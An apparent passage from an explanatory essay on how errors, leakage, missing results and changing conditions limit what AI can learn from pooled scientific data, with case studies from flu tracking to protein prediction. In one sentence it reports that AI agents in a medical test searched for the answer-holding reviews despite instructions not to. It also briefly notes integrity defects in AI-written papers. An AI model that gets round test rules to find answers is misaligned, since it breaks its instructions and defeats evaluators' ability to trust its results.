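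Combining tests only when most of the recorded details matched cut the share of values that differed by more than a factor of ten to 13 percent, but it also made the datasets smaller. Ki should not depend on S, but surprisingly, Ki values from different laboratories were about as noisy as IC50 values. The concentration of the target molecule is therefore only part of the problem.

A superintelligence could apply the formula above to millions of records if the laboratories had recorded S. It could even estimate a missing S from other compounds that both laboratories had tested. If they shared no compounds and had not recorded their conditions, it would have little data from which to estimate S. NIST, the US standards institute, found that the most common problem in published measurements of physical properties was a missing or underestimated uncertainty. Without a realistic uncertainty, nobody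 can tell whether two different values actually disagree.

### Collecting the data

A system has to fetch the right records before it can combine their data. VirBench (2026), a test by Laura Luebbert and her colleagues, consists of 120 requests for virus sequences from NCBI Virus, a public American database. One request was for Ebola genomes, within limits on length and quality, from people in Africa who gave samples in the first half of 2014. The team worked out by hand how many sequences each request should return.

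AI agents, models that can use tools such as web search and code, averaged between 16.9 and 91.3 percent accuracy, and newer models did better. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for the same Ebola sequences three times and returned 106, 15 and 5 of them instead of 266. The researchers then used each set to estimate when the outbreak began. The correct set gave January 2014, and one of the smallest sets gave 1922. The set of 106 was harder to recognise as wrong because it moved the estimate only to April. It lacked the sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic started.

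Luebbert's team then gave the agents a retrieval tool called gget virus, which always follows the same steps and returns the same answer for a given request. With it, every agent scored above 90 percent, and the best reached 99.7 percent. Most of the earlier failures came from a database whose filters work properly only when a person clicks through its website. Luebbert thinks agents may soon cope without the tool. These failures are therefore not a good reason to expect a superintelligence to struggle, though no tool can supply a patient's location if the clinic never recorded it.

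*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) covers subjects that have no database, where researchers must first extract the numbers from papers. It draws on its researchers' work collecting measurements of how electric fields change the way crystals bend light. Errors entered that collection at five stages, and some values were already wrong in the original publications.

### Leakage and mass-produced correlations

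The literature also contains claims about what data can predict, and data leakage has inflated many of them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and their online list has since grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only cases that somebody looked for and found, so they do not show what share of all papers are affected.

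Kapoor and Narayanan also examined studies that predict civil wars. Several had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which gave the model information about the cases it would be tested on. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

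AI agents have created a newer form of leakage by looking up the answers. Jung (2026), in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, describes a test in which agents had to draw conclusions from medical studies on the web. The correct answers came from published reviews of the same studies, and the agents searched for those reviews despite instructions not to.

Papers based on the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) show what can happen when people search good data for patterns on a large scale. The survey combines interviews, physical examinations and blood tests for thousands of Americans. Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers published over a decade that each linked one factor in the survey to one disease (*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries, based on the NHANES US national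 health database*). An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 before 10 October.

Such papers are easy to produce with AI help, because a writer can reuse a template and change the vitamin and the disease. Many used only some years of the survey without giving a good reason, which lets a researcher pick the years that give a significant result. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for testing many hypotheses to 28 papers that each linked something to depression, and only 13 of the links remained significant.

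The NHANES survey itself is sound, and anyone can download its data. A superintelligence could ignore the papers based on it, test all the links between variables at once, and correct properly for the number of tests. But NHANES examines each person only once, so if people with depression eat less fish, the survey can't show whether the depression or the diet came first.

### Using AI to correct the record

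AI can also find mistakes that people have missed for decades. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, used an AI model to predict boiling points. Its predictions kept differing from the values in a chemistry database that goes back more than 75 years. He assumed the model was wrong until he read the original papers and found that the database was. Using the model, he also found a typing error in an old paper and inaccurate measurements that modern reference works had copied from century-old studies.

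Others noticed before Pios that a predictive model can help find errors in data. Qu, Kearsley and colleagues (2022) built a model at NIST that predicts boiling points to within about 6 kelvins, and its predictions also exposed errors in its training data. Many errors remain to be found. Chemical Processing's *Double Check Your Physical Properties Data* compared three major references and found discrepancies for more than half of 73 common chemicals, some large enough to affect engineers' calculations.

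Many researchers discard doubtful values. Espejo, Llombart and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Descriptors from Molecular Dynamics as Machine Learning Features*, dropped any compound whose boiling point differed by more than 10 kelvins between databases. This rule, limits on molecular weight and some other checks reduced the set from about 1,750 compounds to 1,280. An AI that traced each disagreement to its source, as Pios did, might have recovered some of the dropped compounds.

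Computer science is easier to audit because the experiment is often a program. In July 2026 the company SAI Labs had AI agents re-run the experiments in the 168 papers presented as talks at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these papers, 92 made at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 of the 92, and at least 80 percent in only eight, as 程 reports in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026). One paper's main selling point was that its method trained just 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the version its researchers released trained 6.31 percent.

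The AI company Hugging Face organised a larger exercise on papers from the same conference. Over 19 days, volunteers used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266, and an automated judge marked at least one claim as false or disputed in 23 percent, according to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

These numbers overstate the problem, because a low score may mean that a paper is badly documented or that the agent made a mistake, even though the claim is true. Some papers failed because a file was missing or the software had changed, and four in the SAI Labs audit relied on AI models that are no longer online. In the Hugging Face exercise, many volunteers could test claims only on a small scale, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

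Other checkers read papers without running anything. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a program based on GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as a wrong formula or a sum that does not add up. In papers from NeurIPS, another large AI conference, the program found an average of 3.8 errors per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, although longer papers would also contain more errors. Experts examined 316 of the program's findings and confirmed 263 (83 percent). *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* cites this figure but warns that checking numerical results is still much harder. Most of the errors are minor, but about 31 percent of the NeurIPS papers had one that might change how a reader interprets the results.

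AI is also adding errors to the record. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). AI agents seem to be better at checking research than writing it when they can run the experiment. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week trial in which hundreds of agents reviewed one another's work. They reliably found mistakes when they could run the code, but produced few new ideas.

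### Errors that need a new measurement

Rerunning code takes little effort, but repeating a cancer experiment can take months, so it matters which errors a reasoner can correct from the existing record. The easiest to correct is an entry that contradicts its own source. *Predicting Aqueous Solubility of Organic Molecules Using Deep Learning Models* (2021), a study of a database of about 17,000 molecules, gives an example. The model's prediction for one molecule was far from the listed solubility, and the researchers found that the listed value belonged to a different substance, which forms when the molecule breaks down. Anyone who read the source carefully could have corrected the entry.

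For another molecule, the literature contained two solubilities more than a thousandfold apart. The model's prediction was closer to the lower one. This is a good reason to doubt the higher value but doesn't prove that value wrong, because the model learned from other entries in the same database and may have learned their mistakes.

The curators of a materials database had estimated some melting points with a formula. *Materials data validation and imputation with an artificial neural network* (2018) compared 28 of these estimates with a neural network's predictions, using original measurements to judge which was closer. The network was closer in 20 cases and further away in four. The other four had too few original measurements to decide. For one tool steel, the researchers found two measurements, 1,694 and 1,723 kelvins, and the network predicted 1,698. The lower measurement is probably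 right, but someone would have to measure the steel's melting point again to be sure.

A superintelligence might be able to calculate some of these values from basic physics, which would give it evidence independent of the old measurements. This is most promising for small molecules. It is much less promising for claims about how a tumour responds to a drug, because nobody has equations that accurately predict the behaviour of a whole tumour. An error that affects every measurement of a quantity is even harder to find by reasoning, because the records all agree with one another.

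A program that corrects data by looking for odd values may also remove discoveries. The drift in Mercury's orbit was once such a value. In the early 1980s, NASA's software flagged very low satellite readings of ozone over Antarctica as possible errors, and British scientists using a ground instrument were the first to report the ozone hole, in 1985. The rule in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* is to label suspect data, repair them only when somebody can verify the repair, and otherwise keep them away from the model. This protects the model from mistakes, but somebody still has to examine the excluded values.

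### Results that nobody published

Some of the evidence is missing from the record altogether. In a sample of 200 papers, SCORE's researchers found that 90 percent of the reported results were statistically significant. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the hypotheses scientists test are true and that their studies detect a true effect 80 percent of the time. With the usual threshold, about 42 percent of all results should then be significant. To get from 42 to 90 percent by leaving out null results alone, scientists would have to report only about one in twelve of them. (Some may instead have repeated their analysis until it gave a significant result.)

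In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared trial results held by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with those published in journals. American drug companies must register trials with the FDA if they want to use the results to get a drug approved, so the agency's files include trials that never appeared in a journal. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials to be positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published three as the FDA had judged them and 11 in a form that made them look positive. The remaining 22 were not published.

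Combining two sources exposed the problem here, and an AI with access to regulators' files could repeat the comparison for many other drugs. Most laboratory science has no such files. A careful reader can often tell that results are missing when published effects cluster just above the threshold for significance, and can lower the estimate of the effect to compensate. But finding out which compounds failed in a laboratory that kept no record of them requires testing them again.

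## Fitted models in use when the world changes

Even an error-free database can mislead if the world has changed since people collected the data. Two widely used models, one for influenza and one for sepsis, did badly partly for this reason, and both improved when their makers refitted them. But refitting requires data from after the change, and a superintelligence would have to wait for those data too.

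### The rework argument

The critics' claim that equations built on pooled data need endless rework has four steps:

1. Someone fits an equation to data from the past.
2. Later, the process behind the data changes, or people start measuring it differently.
3. The equation then gives wrong answers.
4. Somebody must refit it, and because the world keeps changing, the refitting never ends.

Step 1 is true of every fitted equation by definition. Step 2 is nearly certain for hospitals and markets, but very doubtful for electrons. Step 3 doesn't always follow, because the change may not affect anything the equation uses. A rise in ice cream prices ruined the seaside town's equation for drownings, but would not have affected an equation based on the number of swimmers. Step 4 assumes that nobody can find an equation that already covers the new conditions, and it counts against AI only if refitting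 is slow or expensive.

"Rework" can also mean three different jobs. Sometimes a constant needs updating, as when the town hires lifeguards and a smaller share of swimmers drown. Sometimes the formula needs replacing. If a ferry service opens and passengers fall overboard, multiplying the number of swimmers by a constant will no longer give the right total, and the equation needs a new term. Sometimes only the measurement has changed. If the coroner starts recording boating accidents as drownings, the figures jump although the sea is no more dangerous, and the analyst should correct the records and leave the equation alone. In all three cases, the first sign is a gap between the predicted and recorded numbers, so a program that refits automatically may make the wrong repair.

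### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google began using people's searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, collects doctors' reports of flu-like illness but publishes them a week or two later, whereas Google had its search counts almost at once.

Its engineers took weekly counts of 50 million common searches, compared each with the CDC's past figures, and kept the 45 that matched best, according to the review *Social media*. They then fitted an equation of this form:

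log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(Q / (1 − Q))

Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that are on the list, and a and b are the fitted constants. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* reports the first test, on the 2007–08 season, which the engineers had not used for fitting. The estimates tracked the CDC's figures closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 across nine regions.

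The best-known diagnosis of what later went wrong is *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues. They pointed out that Google had matched 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to fit by luck or because they followed the seasons. Google's engineers had to throw out search terms about high school basketball, which people play in flu season. Lazer and colleagues described the resulting model as part flu detector and part winter detector.

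Swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, out of season. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study by Google and CDC staff, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures fell to 0.29 in the first wave, and that the estimates were too low. People were searching less for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and searches about complications and their symptoms made up 48 percent of the model's volume. The CDC's figures may also have shifted, since there is some evidence that worried people went to the doctor with milder illness than usual.

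That September Google launched a new model that used about 160 searches. Most were about flu itself, and only 11 came from the old list. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.945, but Google had fitted the model to those months. The autumn wave was a fairer test, because most of it came after the fitting. The new model's typical error in that wave was 0.7 percentage points of doctors' visits, compared with 2.3 for the old one. The old model's correlation in the autumn was still 0.92, because its estimates rose and fell at the right times but were much too low.

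In the 2012–13 season the model overestimated flu instead. Its estimates reached more than double the CDC's figure, and it put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Lazer and colleagues suspected Google's changes to its search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as fever and cough. Both could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Outsiders couldn't check this properly, because Google never published the list of searches the model used. Lazer and colleagues doubted that the main cause was the common explanation, that news about a bad flu season made healthy people search, because the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since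 August 2011.

A toy version shows why a larger archive would not have helped. Suppose each flu patient makes ten searches, so the model is:

estimated patients = searches / 10

When each patient makes ten searches, 1,000 patients make 10,000 searches, and dividing by ten gives the right estimate. If a news scare then doubles the number of searches per patient, the same 1,000 patients make 20,000 searches, and the estimate rises to 2,000. Twenty more years of data from before the scare would only give a more precise measurement of the old rate. Even a superintelligence couldn't tell from search counts alone whether there were 1,000 frightened patients or 2,000 calm ones.

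One week of doctors' reports from after the scare began would expose the mistake. But if the program then changes its constant to 20, it will report half the true number of patients once the scare is over. Records of several earlier scares would be more useful, because the program could use them to estimate how much news coverage inflates the count.

Such doctors' reports were available, but the real model did not use them between updates. Lazer and colleagues compared three ways of estimating current flu. Google's model had an average error of 0.486 percentage points, and a simple projection from the CDC's older reports and the time of year had an error of 0.311. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, a quarter less than the projection alone, so the searches did contain useful information. Google's errors also persisted from one week to the next, so a program could have detected and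 largely corrected them. Google recalibrated the model for the 2013–14 season and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Moving a model to a new place can also make it fail. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the model used the same constants at every hospital.

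Researchers usually judge such a model by the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside evaluations of Epic's model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. One suspected reason for this range is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model's scores partly reflected the doctor's opinion. Prescribing habits also vary between hospitals.

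Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses a more flexible type of formula and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can refit it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits:

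| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient above another patient | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the alarm set to catch 60% of cases | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The new version did better at every site. Epic changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from local refitting. Even after the refitting, hospitals needed different alarm settings. To catch 60 percent of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37.

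Most of the alarm's warnings are still false. At Michigan's rates, 10,000 patients would include about 410 who develop sepsis. The alarm would catch about 246 of them and also flag about 1,630 patients who don't have it. These figures leave out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Those patients made up 10 to 30 percent of the sepsis cases at each site.

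A model in use can also distort the data later used to refit it. If an alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early enough to prevent organ damage, the records will show no sepsis, and the alarm will look like a mistake. Wong and colleagues saw no change in sepsis rates after the new version's launch, so there is no sign that this happened at their sites. A much better alarm would change treatment more and so distort the records more.

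### AI weather forecasts on record-breaking days

A traditional weather model starts from today's conditions and uses the physics of air, heat and moisture to calculate what comes next. An AI weather model instead learns from decades of past weather, usually from the ERA5 archive, which combines observations with a physics-based model. If learned patterns fail outside the conditions that produced them, AI forecasts should be worst on days unlike any in the archive.

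Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) seemed to confirm this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On ordinary days in 2020, most of the AI models were more accurate. But HRES was better at almost every forecast range when the weather broke the local record for that month from 1979 to 2017. These cases included 162,751 of record heat. The AI models tended to predict heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

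Part of this may simply come from how the AI models are trained. They learn to make their average squared error as small as possible. Suppose the old record is 40 degrees, and tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 34 or 42. The forecast that minimizes the average squared error is 38, so even a model with exactly the right odds would never forecast the record. A single run of a physics-based model gives something like 34 or 42, so it catches some records and also raises false alarms. Testing only on days when a record fell hides the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran a second test on the cases where a model had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

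Zhang later helped show how much the result depends on the scoring. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of mistake for heat records in 2022:

| Model | Records it missed | Forecast records that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% |
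| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% |

HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, while the AI models forecast too few. HRES does better on a score that ignores false alarms, and the AI models do better on one that penalises them heavily. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that AI models have greater potential accuracy on record-breaking events once a statistical correction has turned each forecast into a set of probabilities.

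Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these models, GenCast and FGN, with the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, while between 9 and 21 percent were hotter than all the AI forecasts. The ranking depended partly on which reconstruction of the weather the researchers treated as the truth, and against one such reconstruction, ERA5, the AI models lost much of their lead. The AI models also did better when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin, with 50 to 52 percent of records above every AI forecast and 62 to 63 percent above every physics-based one. The study covers only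 temperature in a single year, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out limits on how far AI models can extrapolate.

A local record may not be much of an extrapolation anyway, since a record temperature in London can be an ordinary one in Madrid. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested extrapolation more directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024). They trained copies of one AI model on the weather of 1979 to 2015. For some copies, they removed tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 from the data, either worldwide or in a single ocean basin. They then tested the copies on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. All the copies were about equally good at forecasting the world's ordinary weather, but without any strong cyclones in its training data, the model could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When strong storms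 were missing from only one basin, it showed promise in forecasting them there, using what it had learned from storms elsewhere. This supports pooling data from different places. It also suggests that a model, at least one of this older type, can be accurate on average and still fail in conditions that its data never covered.

Cyclone forecasts also show how a fault in the data can remain after a model is updated. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN predicted the positions of about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based forecasts did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, as does ERA5, the dataset on which both were first trained. Their developers had since fine-tuned them on newer data with stronger winds, but the storms in their forecasts were still about as weak as those in ERA5.

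### Replies to the rework argument

One reply is that refitting costs an automated system very little. A program could refit a flu model every night, so endless rework would be no more of a burden than endless bookkeeping. This answers the complaint about effort, but the program still has to find out that something has changed. Suppose that a model's estimates become wrong by a fraction d, and that each new report has a random error of typical size s. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the change at the usual 5 percent threshold, the program needs about this many reports:

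n = (2.8 × s / d)²

If s is 10 percent, one report is enough to detect that the estimates have doubled. Detecting an error of 10 percent takes about eight reports, and an error of 5 percent takes about 31. Collecting 31 reports takes seven months if they are weekly but 31 years if they are yearly, and the world may well change again before then. A better statistical test could shorten the wait somewhat, but shortening it a lot requires other evidence.

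A system that reads widely might have that evidence. Google announced its search engine changes, so an AI that followed the announcements could have doubted the flu model before its estimates went wrong. It would still have needed doctors' reports to measure the error. People can also be slow to adopt a fix. In August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

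Another reply is that physical laws do not change. The equations for moving air are the same in a heatwave as on a mild day, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why HRES did better on records. In any field with such laws, the argument's second step fails. But a law gives a correct forecast only with accurate starting conditions and enough computing power, and weather models also rely on fitted approximations for things too small to calculate, such as clouds. Wessel and colleagues also found that a simple statistical correction, fitted to 2018 and 2019, still improved the physics-based forecasts in 2022. It cut the share of heat records above every forecast from about 40 percent to between 9 and 16 percent.

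The remaining reply is that a model of causes can survive changes that break a correlation. In the toy flu model, infections cause searches, but so does news. A model that includes both could be:

searches = patients × (10 + c × N)

where N is the amount of news coverage and c is a constant. In a scare that doubles the searches, N rises until c × N equals 10, and the model correctly gives 1,000 patients. To estimate c, however, somebody needs data from periods with different amounts of news. The model would also fail if Google redesigned its search page, because nothing in the equation represents the page. A causal model is protected only against the changes that its maker thought to include. A superintelligence would probably include many more of them than people do, but it could not learn the size of an effect that had never varied in its data, unless it could calculate that effect from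 known laws or run an experiment.

### How fast regularities expire in different fields

The rework argument is therefore much stronger in some sciences than in others. This ordering runs from the most stable to the least, and the times are only rough:

| Field | Example of a regularity | How long it lasts | What usually changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | The mass of the electron | No change detected | The detectors and their calibration |
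| Chemistry | The boiling point of a pure liquid at a given pressure | No change detected | Instruments and the purity of samples |
| Molecular biology | How a protein's sequence determines its shape | Far longer than human history | Laboratory methods |
| Climate | The usual range of July temperatures in a city | Decades | Greenhouse gases and land use |
| Medicine | Which hospital records predict sepsis | Years | Treatments, definitions and record-keeping |
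| Epidemiology | How fast a virus spreads | Weeks to years | Variants, immunity and behaviour |
| Economics | How spending responds to a tax cut | Until people's expectations change | Policy, technology and expectations |

A single field can contain both stable and changing regularities. The chemistry by which an antibiotic kills a bacterium does not change, but the share of infections the drug cures falls as resistant bacteria spread. Epidemiologists get weekly reports, so their models can recover quickly, but many economic statistics are monthly or quarterly, and agencies revise them afterwards.

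Economics has the further difficulty that people react to the equations. In the 1960s many economists thought the data showed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In the 1970s unemployment and inflation rose together. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so an equation fitted under the old policy is a poor guide to the new one. A more intelligent forecaster would have the same problem. If investors trust an AI's prediction that a share price will rise next month, they will buy today, and the pattern behind the prediction will disappear.

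For pooled data, the differences between fields matter because a conclusion that combines several of them is only as durable as its least stable part. Suppose a conclusion depends on one finding from chemistry, with a 1 percent chance of going out of date each year, and one about people's behaviour, with a 20 percent chance. These numbers are invented. The probability that both still hold after five years is:

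0.99⁵ × 0.80⁵ = 0.95 × 0.33, or about 0.31

Nearly all the risk comes from the finding about behaviour. An AI that tracked how quickly each kind of finding goes out of date could ask for new measurements of the behaviour but not the chemistry.

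## Reported discoveries in biology, chemistry and materials

AI's best-known scientific success was learning how a protein's sequence determines its shape, one of the most durable regularities in biology. In later, less clear cases, AI systems have found real patterns in old data and proposed experiments that worked, but other scientists dispute how new many of the results are, and people chose nearly all of the problems. Few of the cases combined knowledge from distant fields.

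### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can work out the shape by experiment, but *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes traditional methods such as X-ray crystallography as labour-intensive. Scientists had been trying for about fifty years to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020.

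AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have deposited their results in a common format since the 1970s. Scripps News attributes the program's strength to this narrow, specialised source of data. AlphaFold also used huge collections of protein sequences from many kinds of organisms, because a protein's evolutionary history provides clues to its shape.

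Suppose biologists compare the same protein in 1,000 species. The amino acid at position 20 in the chain has a positive charge in half the species and a negative charge in the other half, and the same is true at position 75. If the two positions varied independently, about 250 species would have a positive charge at both. But suppose none does, because the two charges are always opposite. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein. Like charges repel, so a mutation that gave both positions the same charge would weaken the protein, and natural selection would tend to remove it unless a second mutation made the charges opposite again.

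This is only a correlation, and it has some of the usual problems. Closely related species share amino acids simply because they inherited them. And if position 20 touches 75, and 75 touches 110, then 20 and 110 will also be correlated. But there is no need to work out which position is the cause, because contact is mutual. During training, the program also learned from known structures which correlations meant contact. And the sequences are not quite passive records, because each one survived natural selection. Together they are in effect the results of billions of experiments.

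The testing was also unusually good. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP competition have given entrants the sequences of proteins and asked them to predict structures that experimenters have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. This largely rules out the possibility that a model was trained on the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result.

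AlphaFold 2 predicts a single shape, although many proteins switch between several as they work. Its prediction usually changes little after one mutation, even if that mutation would make the real protein fall apart. It reveals little about the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Its accuracy also drops sharply when the databases contain fewer than about 30 related sequences, which suggests that it relies more on evolutionary patterns than on physics. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also model DNA and small molecules such as drugs, but it doesn't predict whether a drug that binds to a protein will help a patient. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues checked AlphaFold's most confident predictions against experimental data. They found that about a tenth had substantial errors, and recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

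AlphaFold shows that an archive can contain a pattern that no person could find in it, but not that most archives do. Few other subjects have half a century of measurements in one format, a question with a definite answer, and a regular supply of new answers to test predictions against. A superintelligence might manage with less, but it would still need data from which to learn the pattern.

Protein design is the reverse problem, in which the designer picks a task and looks for a sequence that will do it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an exercise in which the company asked two of its Claude models to design proteins that bind to 15 chosen targets, with little help after the first instruction. Outside companies helped test the designs in the laboratory. Pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that 26.7 percent of one model's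 designs and 22.6 percent of the other's worked, and that Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate ranged from 90 percent on some targets to zero on others. This was prospective validation, since nobody had made these proteins before, but people chose the targets, and protein designers had already studied most of them extensively. Binding to a target is also only the first requirement for a drug.

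### Anthropic's repeat arrays

Anthropic's best-publicised discovery came from DNA sequences that were open to anyone. On 23 September 2026, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* introduced the company's new biology group and one of its first results. The group had been studying reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In some phages (viruses that infect bacteria), Claude found the gene for one of these enzymes next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The row resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

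Its scientists chose the family of enzymes and the database, which contained 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, and gave Claude a short brief to look for new systems. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that one AI agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it, and that agents could open new tasks as they went. In that account, the agents ran 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside them, and sent 19 reports to the scientists. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, gives rounder figures of about 950 agents, 3,500 candidates and 20 finalists.

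An agent found ART on a side path in this search. It was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the copies and checked whether anyone had described something similar before reporting to the scientists. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary search program would have missed the pattern. Such programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss anything odd that those features don't cover. A human expert would notice it, but no expert can read billions of sequences.

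The pattern itself is certainly not a coincidence. In a random genome of 250,000 letters, two given stretches of 20 letters have about one chance in a trillion of matching exactly. There are about 31 billion pairs of stretches to compare, so the expected number of matches is about 0.03. ART arrays contain between 3 and 21 evenly spaced copies, which is far less likely to happen by chance than a single match.

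The pattern's function is much less clear. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from the array. In another group's published data on infection with a *Staphylococcus* phage, these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA after 15 minutes, which suggests they have a purpose. But nobody knows what the system does. Constantin reports that the team has yet to show that the enzyme does anything or that it acts on these RNAs. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and did not demonstrate gene editing.

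According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), biologists who published the genome of a phage from American pig farms in 2021 had already identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA associated with it, but had not described the repeats or the partner gene. The DNA had been public for five years, so the finding supports the first of the four conditions, that existing data still contain undiscovered patterns. More experiments are needed to find out whether this one is important.

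Infobae also describes a test of how Claude came to notice the repeats, in which the researchers gave the same sequences to seven Anthropic models. When they pasted the DNA into the question, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90 percent of attempts. When they supplied it as files with analysis tools, one model's success rate fell to 32 percent. In 39 percent of those attempts, the model never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat. A superintelligence would presumably avoid this problem by looking at the data first.

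### The dispute over who found it

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described the same system. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, in an interview that Scripps News carried. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which summarises a New York Times report, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022. He also says his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

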